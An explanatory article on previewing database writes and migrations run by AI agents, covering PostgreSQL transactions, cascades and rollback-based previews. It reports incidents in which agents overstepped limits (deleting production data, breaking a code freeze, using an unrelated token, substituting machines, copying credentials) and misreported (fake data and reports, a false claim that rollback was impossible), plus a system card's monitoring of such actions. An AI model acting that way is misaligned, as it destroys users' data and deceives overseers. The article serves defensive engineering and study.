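# Previewing database writes and schema migrations performed by AI agents

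## How a database write takes effect, and what a preview is

A preview of a database write shows what the write will do before it permanently changes the production database, the live database that real users depend on. Database administrators made such checks by hand long before language models existed, by counting the rows a deletion would remove or rehearsing the change on a spare copy. AI agents, which are language models that issue commands through tools, have made these checks more important. Their commands now include SQL (the language in which most databases accept instructions), commands that restructure a database, and calls to the cloud company that hosts one.

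According to *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), most agents that work with data still only read it, so their mistakes are wrong answers. An agent that writes can do lasting damage. Ang and colleagues point out that the benefits of automation build up gradually over many successful tasks, while a failure such as a deleted production database happens all at once and is hard to reverse. Agents have already deleted data without a preview in incidents involving Replit's coding agent, the software company PocketOS and OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol.

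### Tables, keys and cascades

Relational databases store data in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as an order, and each column holds one attribute of every row, such as the date. *Constraints*, a page in the manual of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, defines a primary key as a column or group of columns that can identify each row, so its values must be unique and never null (empty). A foreign key links two tables by requiring each value in a column of one to match a value in some row of the other. *Foreign Key Constraint*, from Cockroach Labs' documentation of another database, gives the example of customers and orders, in which the database rejects an order whose customer number matches no customer and does not delete a customer who has orders unless someone has defined a cascading action.

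A cascading action determines what happens to a customer's orders when the customer is deleted. By default, PostgreSQL raises an error. If the foreign key is declared with ON DELETE CASCADE, PostgreSQL deletes the orders too. The PostgreSQL manual recommends cascading when one object is a component of another, such as a line item in an order. It advises against cascading when the objects are independent, because an application that wants to delete both should have to run two commands.

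Consider an invented online shop with 200,000 customers and 2,000,000 orders, ten per customer on average. Its designers chose the cascade:

```sql
CREATE TABLE customers (
    customer_id integer PRIMARY KEY,
    email       text
);
CREATE TABLE orders (
    order_id    integer PRIMARY KEY,
    customer_id integer REFERENCES customers ON DELETE CASCADE,
    placed_at   timestamptz,
    paid        boolean,
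    status      text
);
```

This was a doubtful choice by the manual's advice, because the shop's accountants may well need the orders after a customer leaves. A command to delete 1,000 customers refers only to the customers table, but it also deletes about 10,000 orders.

INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE are data statements (DML, for data manipulation language), which change rows. CREATE, ALTER and DROP are schema statements (DDL, for data definition language), which change the structure that holds the rows. PostgreSQL has some protection against careless schema statements. The version 18 manual, in the copy that begriffs keeps online, shows an attempt to drop a products table while an orders table has a foreign key to it. PostgreSQL refuses, and its error message ends with a hint to use DROP ... CASCADE. An agent that reads the error and retries with that command will succeed in dropping the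 table. The cascade would remove only the foreign key, because that is the object that depends on the products table. The orders would stay in place, with product numbers that point to nothing.

### Transactions

PostgreSQL's *Transactions* describes a transaction as several steps bundled into "a single, all-or-nothing operation". In its example, a $100 payment from Alice to Bob takes four updates, one to each person's account and one to each branch's total. Without a transaction, a system failure after the second update would leave Alice charged and Bob unpaid. BEGIN opens a transaction, and COMMIT makes all its changes permanent. ROLLBACK discards them and returns the database to its state before BEGIN, according to Aalto University's *Transactions and multi step operations*.

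Prisma's *Using transactions* explains that the server executes each statement in a transaction as soon as it arrives, without waiting for the COMMIT. The session that opened the transaction sees the changed rows immediately, but other sessions don't see the changes until the commit. Someone can therefore run a deletion, look at what is left, and cancel it, but only before the commit. PostgreSQL writes a transaction's changes to disk before it reports the transaction complete, so a crash a moment later cannot lose them. This guarantee applies to mistaken changes as well as correct ones.

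All of this requires a BEGIN statement. Without one, according to PostgreSQL's *BEGIN*, the database runs in autocommit mode, where each statement is its own transaction and commits as soon as it succeeds. An agent that sends an UPDATE on its own therefore has no chance to inspect the result and undo it before it commits. Some client libraries (the code through which a program talks to the database) issue BEGIN and COMMIT automatically, and the PostgreSQL documentation advises users to check their library's documentation. An agent can't tell from a success message alone whether a change is already permanent.

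### How a command finds its database

Teams usually put schema statements in schema migrations instead of typing them into a production database by hand. Each migration is a versioned file of statements that moves a database from one structure to the next. A migration tool runs the files in order and records in the database which ones it has applied, so a developer's laptop, a test server and production can all end up with the same structure. When someone changes one of these databases outside the files, its structure no longer matches them, which is known as drift.

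The same migration command can run against any of these databases. The connection string, a line of text with a user name, password, server address and database name, determines which one. Programs commonly read it from an environment variable, a named setting outside the code, which developers often keep in a plain text file named .env in the project folder. A project may have one such file for development and another for production. The SQL itself doesn't identify the server, so `DELETE FROM orders` looks the same whether the target database, the one the command connects to, holds fifty test orders or the shop's two million.

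Agents can reach a database in several ways. A SQL tool is a function that takes a statement as text, sends it to the database and returns rows or an error. With a command line, the agent can run the database's own client program or a migration tool, and these usually use whatever connection string they find in the folder. Through a cloud provider's interface, the agent can delete an entire database server or its storage, and ROLLBACK cannot undo this because the request never passes through the database's transaction system. Ang and colleagues describe a less direct route, in which an agent sends a request to a web service and the service's own code starts background jobs, calls outside services and changes the database.

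Agents that use a SQL tool explore the database before answering. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) recorded OpenAI's o3 model attempting 22 data analysis tasks twice each. An attempt took 12.67 SQL queries on average, about seven of which explored tables and columns. About half of the attempts ended in a correct answer. Exploring tables and columns shows a model the column names and typical values, but the model has to check separately how many rows a later UPDATE will change.

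### A missing condition

Suppose the shop's manager tells an agent to cancel all orders that have been unpaid for more than 30 days. The two million orders divide as follows.

| | Older than 30 days | 30 days or newer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | 50,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Paid | 1,850,000 | 90,000 | 1,940,000 |
| Total | 1,900,000 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |

The agent should cancel 50,000 orders. It remembers the age and forgets the payment:

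```sql
-- what the manager asked for
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE paid = false AND placed_at < now() - interval '30 days';

-- what the agent writes
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE placed_at < now() - interval '30 days';
```

The agent's version would cancel 1,900,000 orders, 38 times the intended number, and 1,850,000 of them belong to people who have paid. PostgreSQL would run it without an error because the syntax is correct, the columns exist, and constraints limit which values a row may contain but don't check whether the statement selects the right rows. The UPDATE also overwrites the old status, so once it commits, the table no longer shows which orders had been delivered and which had been returned.

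The shop presumably has backups. The simplest kind is a dump, a file from which the database can rebuild its tables. According to an online PostgreSQL book by cloudstreet-dev, a daily dump is often enough below 50 gigabytes, but a large database takes hours to dump and longer to restore, and a dump holds the data only as it was when somebody made it. Point-in-time recovery is more precise because it uses the log that PostgreSQL keeps of every change to its data files, described in PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*. According to begriffs' copy of the version 18 manual, an administrator can replay that log on top of an older full copy and stop at any chosen moment.

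Stopping the replay just before the mistake also discards everything that came after it. If the agent ran its UPDATE at 14:00 and somebody noticed at 17:00, the shop would lose three hours of data, including every payment and, at its usual pace, about 400 new orders. Its staff could instead restore the old state on a second server and copy only the status column back. This keeps the new orders, but until they finish, the warehouse works from a list that shows nearly every order as cancelled. Backups are still necessary for the cases that a preview misses.

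### Four ways to preview a change

The preview that takes the least work is reading the statement, which touches no database. A person who compares the agent's UPDATE with the manager's instruction may spot the missing condition. A migration linter, a program that flags risky statements by rule, also works from the text alone, as does anyone who reviews the steps a migration tool prints before it acts. However, the text does not contain the number 1,900,000, so a reader has to infer the effect.

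Limited evidence from Ang and colleagues suggests that language models are not dependable readers either. They gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 a query, a simple rule about the data (for example, that an average quantity stay below 30) and the first 100 rows of the result, and asked whether the query broke the rule. Over 13 queries, the models reached an F1 score of only 0.4, where 1 means no missed violations and no false alarms. The test was small and concerned the use of data more than damage to it, and newer models have since replaced both. Still, a model can't determine the average of a large table from a query's text and 100 rows.

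Estimating the effect shows how many rows a statement will touch. PostgreSQL can predict this from its statistics without running the statement, which gives the planner estimate, or the agent can count the matching rows with a SELECT that uses the same WHERE clause. For the shop, an exact count would be 1,900,000, which is much more helpful if someone expected about 50,000 than if nobody had any expectation. Liu and colleagues propose that databases give an agent an estimate of the computation a query will need before it runs, so that the agent can narrow the request. Their aim was to save computing time, but a database could report the number of rows to be written in the same way.

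A third option is to run the statement in a transaction and then undo it: BEGIN, run the UPDATE, look at the changed rows, then ROLLBACK. This shows the statement's effect on the real data, including any changes the database makes as a result, such as cascades. But it runs on the production database, which locks each changed row until the transaction ends, so other sessions must wait to change those rows. In the shop, 95% of all orders would stay locked while the reviewer decided.

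Running the statement on a copy avoids that wait. A full copy of a large database is slow and expensive to make, so some systems offer a copy-on-write branch, which shares unchanged storage with its parent and copies only the data that changes. At Neon, which offers PostgreSQL with branching, Liu and colleagues observed that agents created 20 times as many branches and performed 50 times as many rollbacks as humans. These figures don't show how often an experiment came before a write to production. A change rehearsed on a branch still has to be made separately on the production database.

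### Three questions for any preview

Each of these methods can give a correct result that misleads the person who relies on it, depending on the answers to three questions.

A preview can mislead if it looks at the wrong database. If the agent counts the old orders on a developer's laptop with 500 test orders, it may report 475, and the reviewer will see a harmless number. Mistaking the live database for a disposable one is worse. Prisma's migration tool computes its plans using a shadow database, a disposable database that it empties and rebuilds. In 2026, production databases were lost because the live database's address had been set as the shadow database's address.

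The statement that runs can differ from the one previewed, because a language model may write the two separately. It could count the orders with the payment condition, report 50,000, obtain approval, and then leave the condition out of the UPDATE. Even identical text can act on different rows later. The shop receives about 3,300 orders a day, so about as many pass the 30-day mark each day, and an UPDATE approved on Friday would change a different set of orders if it ran on Monday.

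A row count does not always show the effect that matters. For the mistaken UPDATE, it is enough to show that something is wrong. For the deletion of 1,000 customers, a count of customers leaves out the 10,000 orders deleted with them. For a schema change, the row count may be irrelevant, because the harm comes from losing a column or from locking the whole orders table, which stops customers from checking out. Some effects happen outside the database. If the shop's software sends an email and a refund for every cancelled order, a row count includes neither, and restoring the orders' old status does not bring the money back.

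## Deletions with no preview: Replit, PocketOS and GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2025, April 2026 and July 2026, AI agents deleted live data belonging to three developers, and in each case nobody saw what the command would remove before it ran. The first agent ran a command that restructures a database, the second deleted the disk that held a database, and the third emptied tables with one SQL statement. A preview designed for one of these commands could easily have missed the effects of another.

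### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs a website where people build software by describing it to an AI agent, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community and events company for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025 and posted about it as he went. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had a prototype within hours and was soon paying hundreds of dollars on top of his $25 monthly plan. By 18 July he was complaining that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

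Lemkin had instructed the agent, in a project file named replit.md, to make no changes without explicit permission and to always show proposed changes before making them, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent nevertheless ran `npm run db:push`, which starts a script defined by the project. Scripts named db:push commonly run Drizzle, a toolkit that compares the tables declared in a project's code with those in the database and alters the database to match.

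At the time, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, so the agent could reach live data through the same connection it used for experiments, with no special credential. The loss came to 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*. Lemkin's team had never imagined that the preview and development databases were the same.

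When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent answered that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty and had then run the command. If the tables were already empty, something before db:push had emptied them. If the agent's query came back empty for some other reason, such as a bug, the data may have been intact until the command ran. Lemkin published screenshots of the agent's replies, but as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025) points out, he did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

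The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he posted that the rollback had worked. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that reverts database changes along with code, but according to SaaStr the agent had no access to Replit's documentation. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", which may mean only that he started the rollback himself. In posts reported by heise, he said the app was a demo holding real data and put his loss at about 100 hours of work. If he had believed the agent and started again, its false answer would have done him more harm than the deletion did.

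Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. Over the following weekend his team began giving each app separate development and production databases. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation and promised a planning-only mode, which it released on 5 September (Replit, 2025). In plan mode a user can ask questions and have the agent write a to-do list before it builds anything. SaaStr doubted, with some reason, that this would enforce a code freeze. On 20 July the agent had broken another freeze seconds after Lemkin posted that freezes were unenforceable.

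Replit's *Development and production* describes a current arrangement that goes much further. The agent cannot modify the production database, and it reads live data through a read replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. Structural changes that the agent makes in development still reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could remove data and offers a trial of the app on a migrated copy of production, then applies the changes only after the user approves them. If a column was only renamed and the user doesn't confirm this, publishing drops its data. For mistakes that get through, Replit's *Data recovery* lists a point-in-time restore of the production database, with seven days of history on the Core plan.

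Separating the databases took longer than the first announcement implied. Under Replit's older system, an app copied from another app kept the original's connection string, so both used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

A printed plan of the changes db:push was about to make, or a count of the rows in the affected tables, could have helped prevent the deletion. But replit.md already required the agent to show its changes first, and that rule worked only if the agent followed it. A preview protects the database only if the tool blocks the change until a person approves it. The preview also has to come from the database or the migration tool. Lemkin's agent had been producing fake reports that same week, so its own summary of a planned change would have been unreliable.

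### PocketOS, April 2026

A SQL preview would not have helped PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records, mostly for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent was working for the company's founder, Jer Crane, in its staging environment, a test copy of the system. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted the next day, is the fullest account of what happened. Some reports date the deletion to 25 April, but that is the date of his post, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives the 24th.

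When a credential didn't match, the agent set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS. It needed an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could do anything else. The agent then sent Railway a single web request with the volumeDelete instruction and the volume's ID. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

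Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, and its documentation warned that wiping the volume deletes them. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing his newest customers, but their accounts were missing from the restored database.

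News reports disagree about how much data PocketOS lost for good, mainly because they appeared at different times. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the three months of data since the old backup as permanently lost. This matched what Crane knew on 25 April, more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. On 27 April he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. PocketOS therefore ran on the old backup for a few days before getting the missing three months back.

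Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who never set up backups of their own. The deletion had cascaded to the backup records, so the backups looked unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Abdelwahab defends how the API handled the deletion: "The request was authenticated, and our API honored it", as it would have done for a command typed by a person or sent by a deployment script. But Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo the same deletion, while a request through the API took effect immediately.

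Railway had known about this gap. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before Crane's loss. A Railway employee replied that volumeDelete deletes a volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window covers only deletions through the dashboard. Railway also had the technology to delay deletions, since Abdelwahab had earlier described the program that schedules them. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to API deletions and also delayed the deletion of backups.

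Crane also wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but admits that the process for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest to get. He is right that narrower tokens existed, and a token limited to staging should have kept the agent away from the production volume. But these tokens differ in how much of an account they cover, and Abdelwahab describes none that allows changes to domains but forbids deletions, which is what Crane needed.

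SQL previews could not have caught this deletion, because the agent sent its request to Railway and PostgreSQL never received a statement. An infrastructure command also deleted DataTalks.Club's database in March 2026.

A person asked to approve the agent's request would have seen the alarming word volumeDelete and an identification number beginning 3d2c42fb. They could not have told from the number whether the volume belonged to staging or production. The agent later explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, so a summary it wrote would probably have repeated the error. A useful preview would have shown the volume's environment, the service using it and the amount of data on it, all looked up at Railway by that number.

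Railway had something close to this. Its dashboard can collect changes to a project, including the removal of a database, show them as a diff, and apply them only when someone presses deploy. The agent's request bypassed that step. Delayed deletion doesn't require anyone to review changes in advance, but it would have been enough here because Crane noticed the loss and was writing to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

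Railway's delay protects the disk but not the tables on it. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had dropped a group of tables with an SQL statement and asked for the same recovery that PocketOS had received. The customer was told that the cases were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume itself and Railway keeps safeguards for events at that level, in that case a snapshot. Teams that let agents use both SQL and a cloud interface need a check on each.

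### GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026

The third deletion was an ordinary SQL statement sent to the wrong address. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, on 9 July 2026. Four days later a software engineer, Bruno Lemos, asked it for seed data, the sample records that developers load into a test database. What followed is in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026), part of a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The agent ran the project's test suite and then began a cleanup that executed this statement:

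```sql
TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE;
```

The project's setting for the test database contained the address of the live Neon database. The same kind of mix-up caused the 2026 wipes through Prisma's shadow database.

TRUNCATE empties a table and has no WHERE clause to limit it. With CASCADE, PostgreSQL also empties every table whose foreign keys refer to the first, and then any tables that refer to those. In the online shop, truncating the customers table this way would remove all 200,000 customers and all 2,000,000 orders, including any orders with no customer number, even if the foreign key did not use ON DELETE CASCADE. DROP TABLE ... CASCADE, by contrast, would leave the orders in place.

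Test suites often clean up like this, because tests leave rows behind and the next run needs empty tables. The statement would have been correct on a disposable database. If the cleanup was part of the test suite, a colleague of Lemos's who ran the tests with the same settings would have emptied the same tables. Lemos blamed the model, writing in a post quoted by nocode.tech that this had never happened to him "with any other model, ever". Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes a screenshot in which Sol acknowledged that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". The incident entry's summary does not include the number of rows lost or any sign of a recovery.

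OpenAI had warned of such behaviour on the day of the release. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor GPT-5.5, sometimes by taking actions that nobody requested. OpenAI adds that the absolute rates remain low.

The finding comes largely from a simulation. OpenAI took the beginnings of internal coding sessions, had each model continue from the same point, and used an automated monitor to grade the severity of the final step from 0 to 4. Another model imitated the tools' responses, so the continuations did not act on real systems. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real session from a pair, it picked the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the imitation were perfect. Sol more often took actions of severity 3, which OpenAI defines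 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI had not seen Sol reach severity 4, which requires a broader misaligned plan.

OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored its staff's use of Sol, which makes the simulated result more believable. In one session, a user had authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it substituted three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that one machine might have lost unsaved work. A preview listing the target machines beside the three the user had named would have exposed the substitution. In another session, Sol searched hidden stores of credentials and copied access tokens to a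 second machine without the user's authorisation. This resembles the PocketOS agent's search for a token, although a different company built the model behind that agent.

OpenAI attributes most of the misaligned behaviour in coding to excessive eagerness to finish a task and a tendency to treat any action as permitted unless someone has explicitly prohibited it. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence explains part of the increase. Sol's results were more favourable on a separate system card test, which measures whether a model can finish a job without overwriting changes that testers have planted in its workspace. Sol matched GPT-5.5 on the combined score for finishing and not overwriting, but scored slightly lower on avoiding overwrites alone. The test concerns a user's work in progress, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model behaves when a setting labelled "test" leads to production.

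Lemos's case fits the system card's finding only in part. Running the test suite went beyond a request for sample data, but the statement reached live data because of a setting in the project. After Lemos and others complained, OpenAI acknowledged the reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards. According to a press report collected by the AI Incident Database, the company described the rare erasures as an "honest mistake". The system card had already advised people to supervise the model when it works as a coding agent, particularly over long sessions.

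Supervision would have helped Lemos only if he had known what to look for. A reviewer would expect to see `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE` in a test cleanup. Running it in a transaction and checking the result would have shown an empty users table, which is what a cleanup should produce. The row count beforehand would have been a better clue, since a test database usually holds a few invented users and a live one holds real customers. More simply, the test runner could have compared the server's address with a list of production addresses and stopped before the first test if it found a match. If the tests had run on a separate branch of the Neon database, the truncation would have emptied only that branch.

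OpenAI's monitors can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. The system card reports that Sol described planned deletions more explicitly there than GPT-5.5 did, which makes destructive behaviour easier to detect. But if Sol mistook Lemos's database for a test database, its reasoning would have described a routine cleanup, and a monitor would have had the same wrong information about the target.

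### Incident reports as evidence

These accounts are good evidence that the events they describe can happen, especially where a company with reason to dispute a customer's story has confirmed it. Masad wrote publicly that Replit's agent had deleted data from a production database while working in development. Abdelwahab published the same request that Crane had, including the first digits of the volume's number. Lemos's case has weaker support, because OpenAI acknowledged only reports of deletions in general and the AI Incident Database qualifies the details with "reportedly".

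Most of the detail still comes from the people who suffered the loss, and they wrote in anger while the incidents were still unfolding. Crane set out to blame Cursor and Railway, and he published before he knew that Railway could restore his data. The companies have interests too. Railway's account recommends its own tools for agents. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues on the blog of Prisma, which makes database tools, that such disasters are failures of tools and not of agents. He includes the case of an agent that dropped 87 tables. Accounts also differ on simple details. SaaStr describes eleven warnings in capital letters against changing code during the freeze. The Register quotes Lemkin on the eleven warnings just after his complaint that the agent had invented a database of 4,000 people, so it is unclear which instruction he had repeated.

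The agents' own explanations are the least reliable evidence in the record, although headlines featured them prominently. When someone asks a language model why it did something, it writes a plausible answer from the conversation so far, which may not describe what caused the action. Lemkin's agent said it had panicked, and when he asked it to rate the severity of its error, it answered 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The same agent had been confidently wrong about whether he could recover the data. Crane published his agent's answer as a confession, but the only system rule the agent quoted in full forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be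 skeptical of the details because the chatbot had supplied some of them.

Incident catalogues can preserve early versions of a story. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI incident monitor and marks its summaries as AI-generated. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* still refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had his records back within days. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage but doesn't mention the restoration. In Crane's post, 30 hours was how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data, and by then his customers were working again from the old backup.

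These three cases can't be used to calculate how often agents delete live data, because nobody has published the number of sessions in which agents could have written to a live database. Counting news stories doesn't help, since one incident can produce several (the AI Incident Database lists four reports for Lemos's database alone) and people with large followings get more coverage. The system card compares two models under the same conditions, but OpenAI warns that its internal traffic differs from that of outside users. The reports also leave out deletions that somebody prevented, such as when a developer sees 1,900,000 rows in a preview and cancels the command, so they can't show how often previews already work.

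## Running a write in a PostgreSQL transaction and rolling it back

An agent can catch the shop's faulty UPDATE, which left out the payment condition, by running it inside a transaction and cancelling the transaction.

```sql
BEGIN;

WITH changed AS (
    UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
    WHERE placed_at < now() - interval '30 days'
    RETURNING order_id, paid
)
SELECT paid, count(*) FROM changed GROUP BY paid;

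--  paid  |  count
-- -------+---------
--  false |   50000
--  true  | 1850000

ROLLBACK;
```

The RETURNING clause makes the UPDATE return columns from every row it changed, as a SELECT would. The WITH clause names those rows `changed`, and the last query counts them inside the database, so the agent receives two numbers instead of 1.9 million rows. They add up to 1,900,000 orders, far more than the 50,000 that the manager wanted to cancel. After the rollback, the agent adds the missing condition and tries again:

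```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE paid = false AND placed_at < now() - interval '30 days';
-- PostgreSQL answers: UPDATE 50000

COMMIT;
```

Grouping by payment makes the mistake obvious, but an agent that forgot about payment when it wrote the UPDATE would probably ask only for the total. A sample of complete rows is a better safeguard because it includes columns the agent didn't think about. In a random sample of ten of the 1,900,000 orders, customers would normally have paid for nine or ten.

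By default, the `RETURNING` clause of an UPDATE returns only the new values, so every order in the sample would have the status "cancelled". Since version 18, a query can request both values with `RETURNING old.status, new.status`. The reviewer would then see that the statement cancels orders the shop has already delivered.

### Row versions and the cost of a preview

ROLLBACK is nearly instant even after 1,900,000 changes because PostgreSQL has not overwritten any rows. An UPDATE writes a new version of each row and marks the old version with the number of the transaction that replaced it. Other sessions keep reading the old versions until that transaction commits. On ROLLBACK, PostgreSQL records that the transaction was aborted, and every session then ignores the new versions, so PostgreSQL doesn't need to copy the old data back.

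The UPDATE still runs in full on the shop's live server, and it holds its row locks until the ROLLBACK. Customers can still look at their orders, since reading doesn't wait for these locks, but a payment that marks an old order that the UPDATE has locked as paid has to wait. If the payment and the preview each hold a row that the other needs, PostgreSQL resolves the deadlock by cancelling one of them, possibly the payment. A statement timeout limits how long the UPDATE can run and so how long others wait. A lock timeout cancels the UPDATE if it waits too long for a row that another transaction has locked.

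The rollback also leaves 1,900,000 dead row versions, which nearly doubles the size of a table with two million orders. PostgreSQL's clean-up process, VACUUM, starts automatically by default once dead rows exceed about a fifth of the table. It frees the space for new rows but usually doesn't shrink the file. A committed update leaves just as many dead rows, because the old row versions become dead instead of the new ones, so previewing an update and then running it doubles the clean-up.

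PostgreSQL also writes a transaction's changes to the log that point-in-time recovery replays, and it does this before the transaction commits or rolls back. A rolled-back update therefore takes up space in the log archive, and every read replica has to process it, so replicas may fall behind.

These drawbacks are minor for the correct UPDATE of 50,000 orders and greatest for the statements that most need a preview. An agent can reduce them by first counting the matching rows with a SELECT and running the write only if the count is plausible. The SELECT changes no data and doesn't block other sessions' updates.

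### What a rollback does not undo or show

Many tables number their rows from a sequence, a counter in the database. According to the PostgreSQL manual, rolling back a transaction does not return the numbers it took with `nextval`, because other transactions using the sequence would otherwise have to wait for it to finish. If the shop numbers its orders this way, previewing an INSERT of 500 orders uses up 500 numbers, and the real INSERT will assign different ones. The gaps are harmless unless somebody depends on unbroken numbering, which sequences cannot guarantee, according to the manual.

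The function `setval`, which sets the counter to a chosen value, can do real damage. Its effect is visible to other sessions immediately and survives a rollback. An agent that wanted to clear out test orders and start again from 1 might preview this:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders;
SELECT setval('orders_order_id_seq', 1, false);
ROLLBACK;
```

On the live database, the rollback restores all two million orders but leaves the counter at 1. The next sale gets order number 1, which already exists, so PostgreSQL rejects the sale. Later sales fail for the same reason until somebody corrects the counter. `ALTER SEQUENCE ... RESTART` also resets the counter, but PostgreSQL undoes that reset on rollback.

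ROLLBACK also cannot undo calls to outside systems. A trigger, which is code that the database runs automatically when a table changes, can make such calls. Suppose a trigger on the orders table asks the payment company for a refund whenever a paid order becomes cancelled. The preview of the faulty UPDATE would then request 1,850,000 refunds before anyone saw the row count. The documentation for Socket's *sw-postgres-mcp*, a tool that previews agents' writes by rolling them back, advises users to treat the preview itself as having side effects if a table has such a trigger.

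A trigger can instead use NOTIFY, PostgreSQL's command for sending a message to other programs connected to the database. PostgreSQL holds these messages until the transaction commits and discards them on rollback. The preview is therefore harmless, but it doesn't show the refunds that a commit would start. It works better for previews if the trigger adds a row to a table of pending refunds, which a separate program processes later. The reviewer can count those rows while the transaction is open, and ROLLBACK removes them.

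The row count also leaves out cascades, such as the 10,000 orders that disappear with 1,000 customers. The agent can find them before the rollback in `pg_stat_xact_user_tables`, a built-in view that counts the rows inserted, updated and deleted in each table during the current transaction:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE customer_id <= 1000;
-- DELETE 1000

SELECT relname, n_tup_del
FROM pg_stat_xact_user_tables WHERE n_tup_del > 0;
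--  customers |  1000
--  orders    | 10000

SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE;
ROLLBACK;
```

The SET CONSTRAINTS line catches errors that would otherwise appear only at commit. PostgreSQL normally checks a foreign key at the end of each statement, but it checks a key declared DEFERRABLE INITIALLY DEFERRED only when the transaction commits, according to PostgreSQL's *SET CONSTRAINTS* documentation. Deferring the check lets a transaction be temporarily inconsistent, for example while it inserts two rows that refer to each other.

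If the shop had declared its foreign key this way and without the cascade, deleting the 1,000 customers would succeed in a preview, because the rollback comes before the check. The real deletion would fail at COMMIT because about 10,000 orders would refer to customers who no longer exist. SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE makes PostgreSQL run the postponed checks immediately, and fails if the data violates any of them. It applies to foreign keys, primary keys, unique constraints and exclusion constraints (which can forbid overlapping bookings of one room, for example). PostgreSQL never postpones NOT NULL and CHECK constraints. The command also runs any constraint triggers that were waiting for the commit, including any outside calls they make.

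A preview that misses a deferred constraint violation is less serious than one that misses a cascade, because a failed COMMIT leaves the data unchanged. The greater risk is that an agent responds to the error by deleting the 10,000 orders to finish the job.

### Statements that a rollback cannot preview

PostgreSQL can roll back most schema statements, including DROP TABLE, although these take stronger locks than an UPDATE. MySQL, another widely used open-source database, cannot. MySQL lists dozens of statements that implicitly commit the current transaction before they run, including ALTER TABLE, DROP TABLE and TRUNCATE TABLE, and most of them commit again afterwards. An agent that uses the PostgreSQL method on MySQL might send this:

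```sql
START TRANSACTION;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE placed_at < NOW() - INTERVAL 30 DAY;
DROP TABLE old_orders;
ROLLBACK;
```

MySQL commits the UPDATE when it reaches the DROP, drops the table and commits again. The ROLLBACK then has nothing to undo, so the attempted preview has cancelled 1,900,000 orders and deleted a table. Dropping a temporary table, which lasts only until the end of a session, doesn't commit the transaction (MySQL, *DROP TABLE Statement*), but a rollback doesn't restore the table. MariaDB, a database descended from MySQL, also has implicit commits (MariaDB, *SQL statements Causing an Implicit Commit*).

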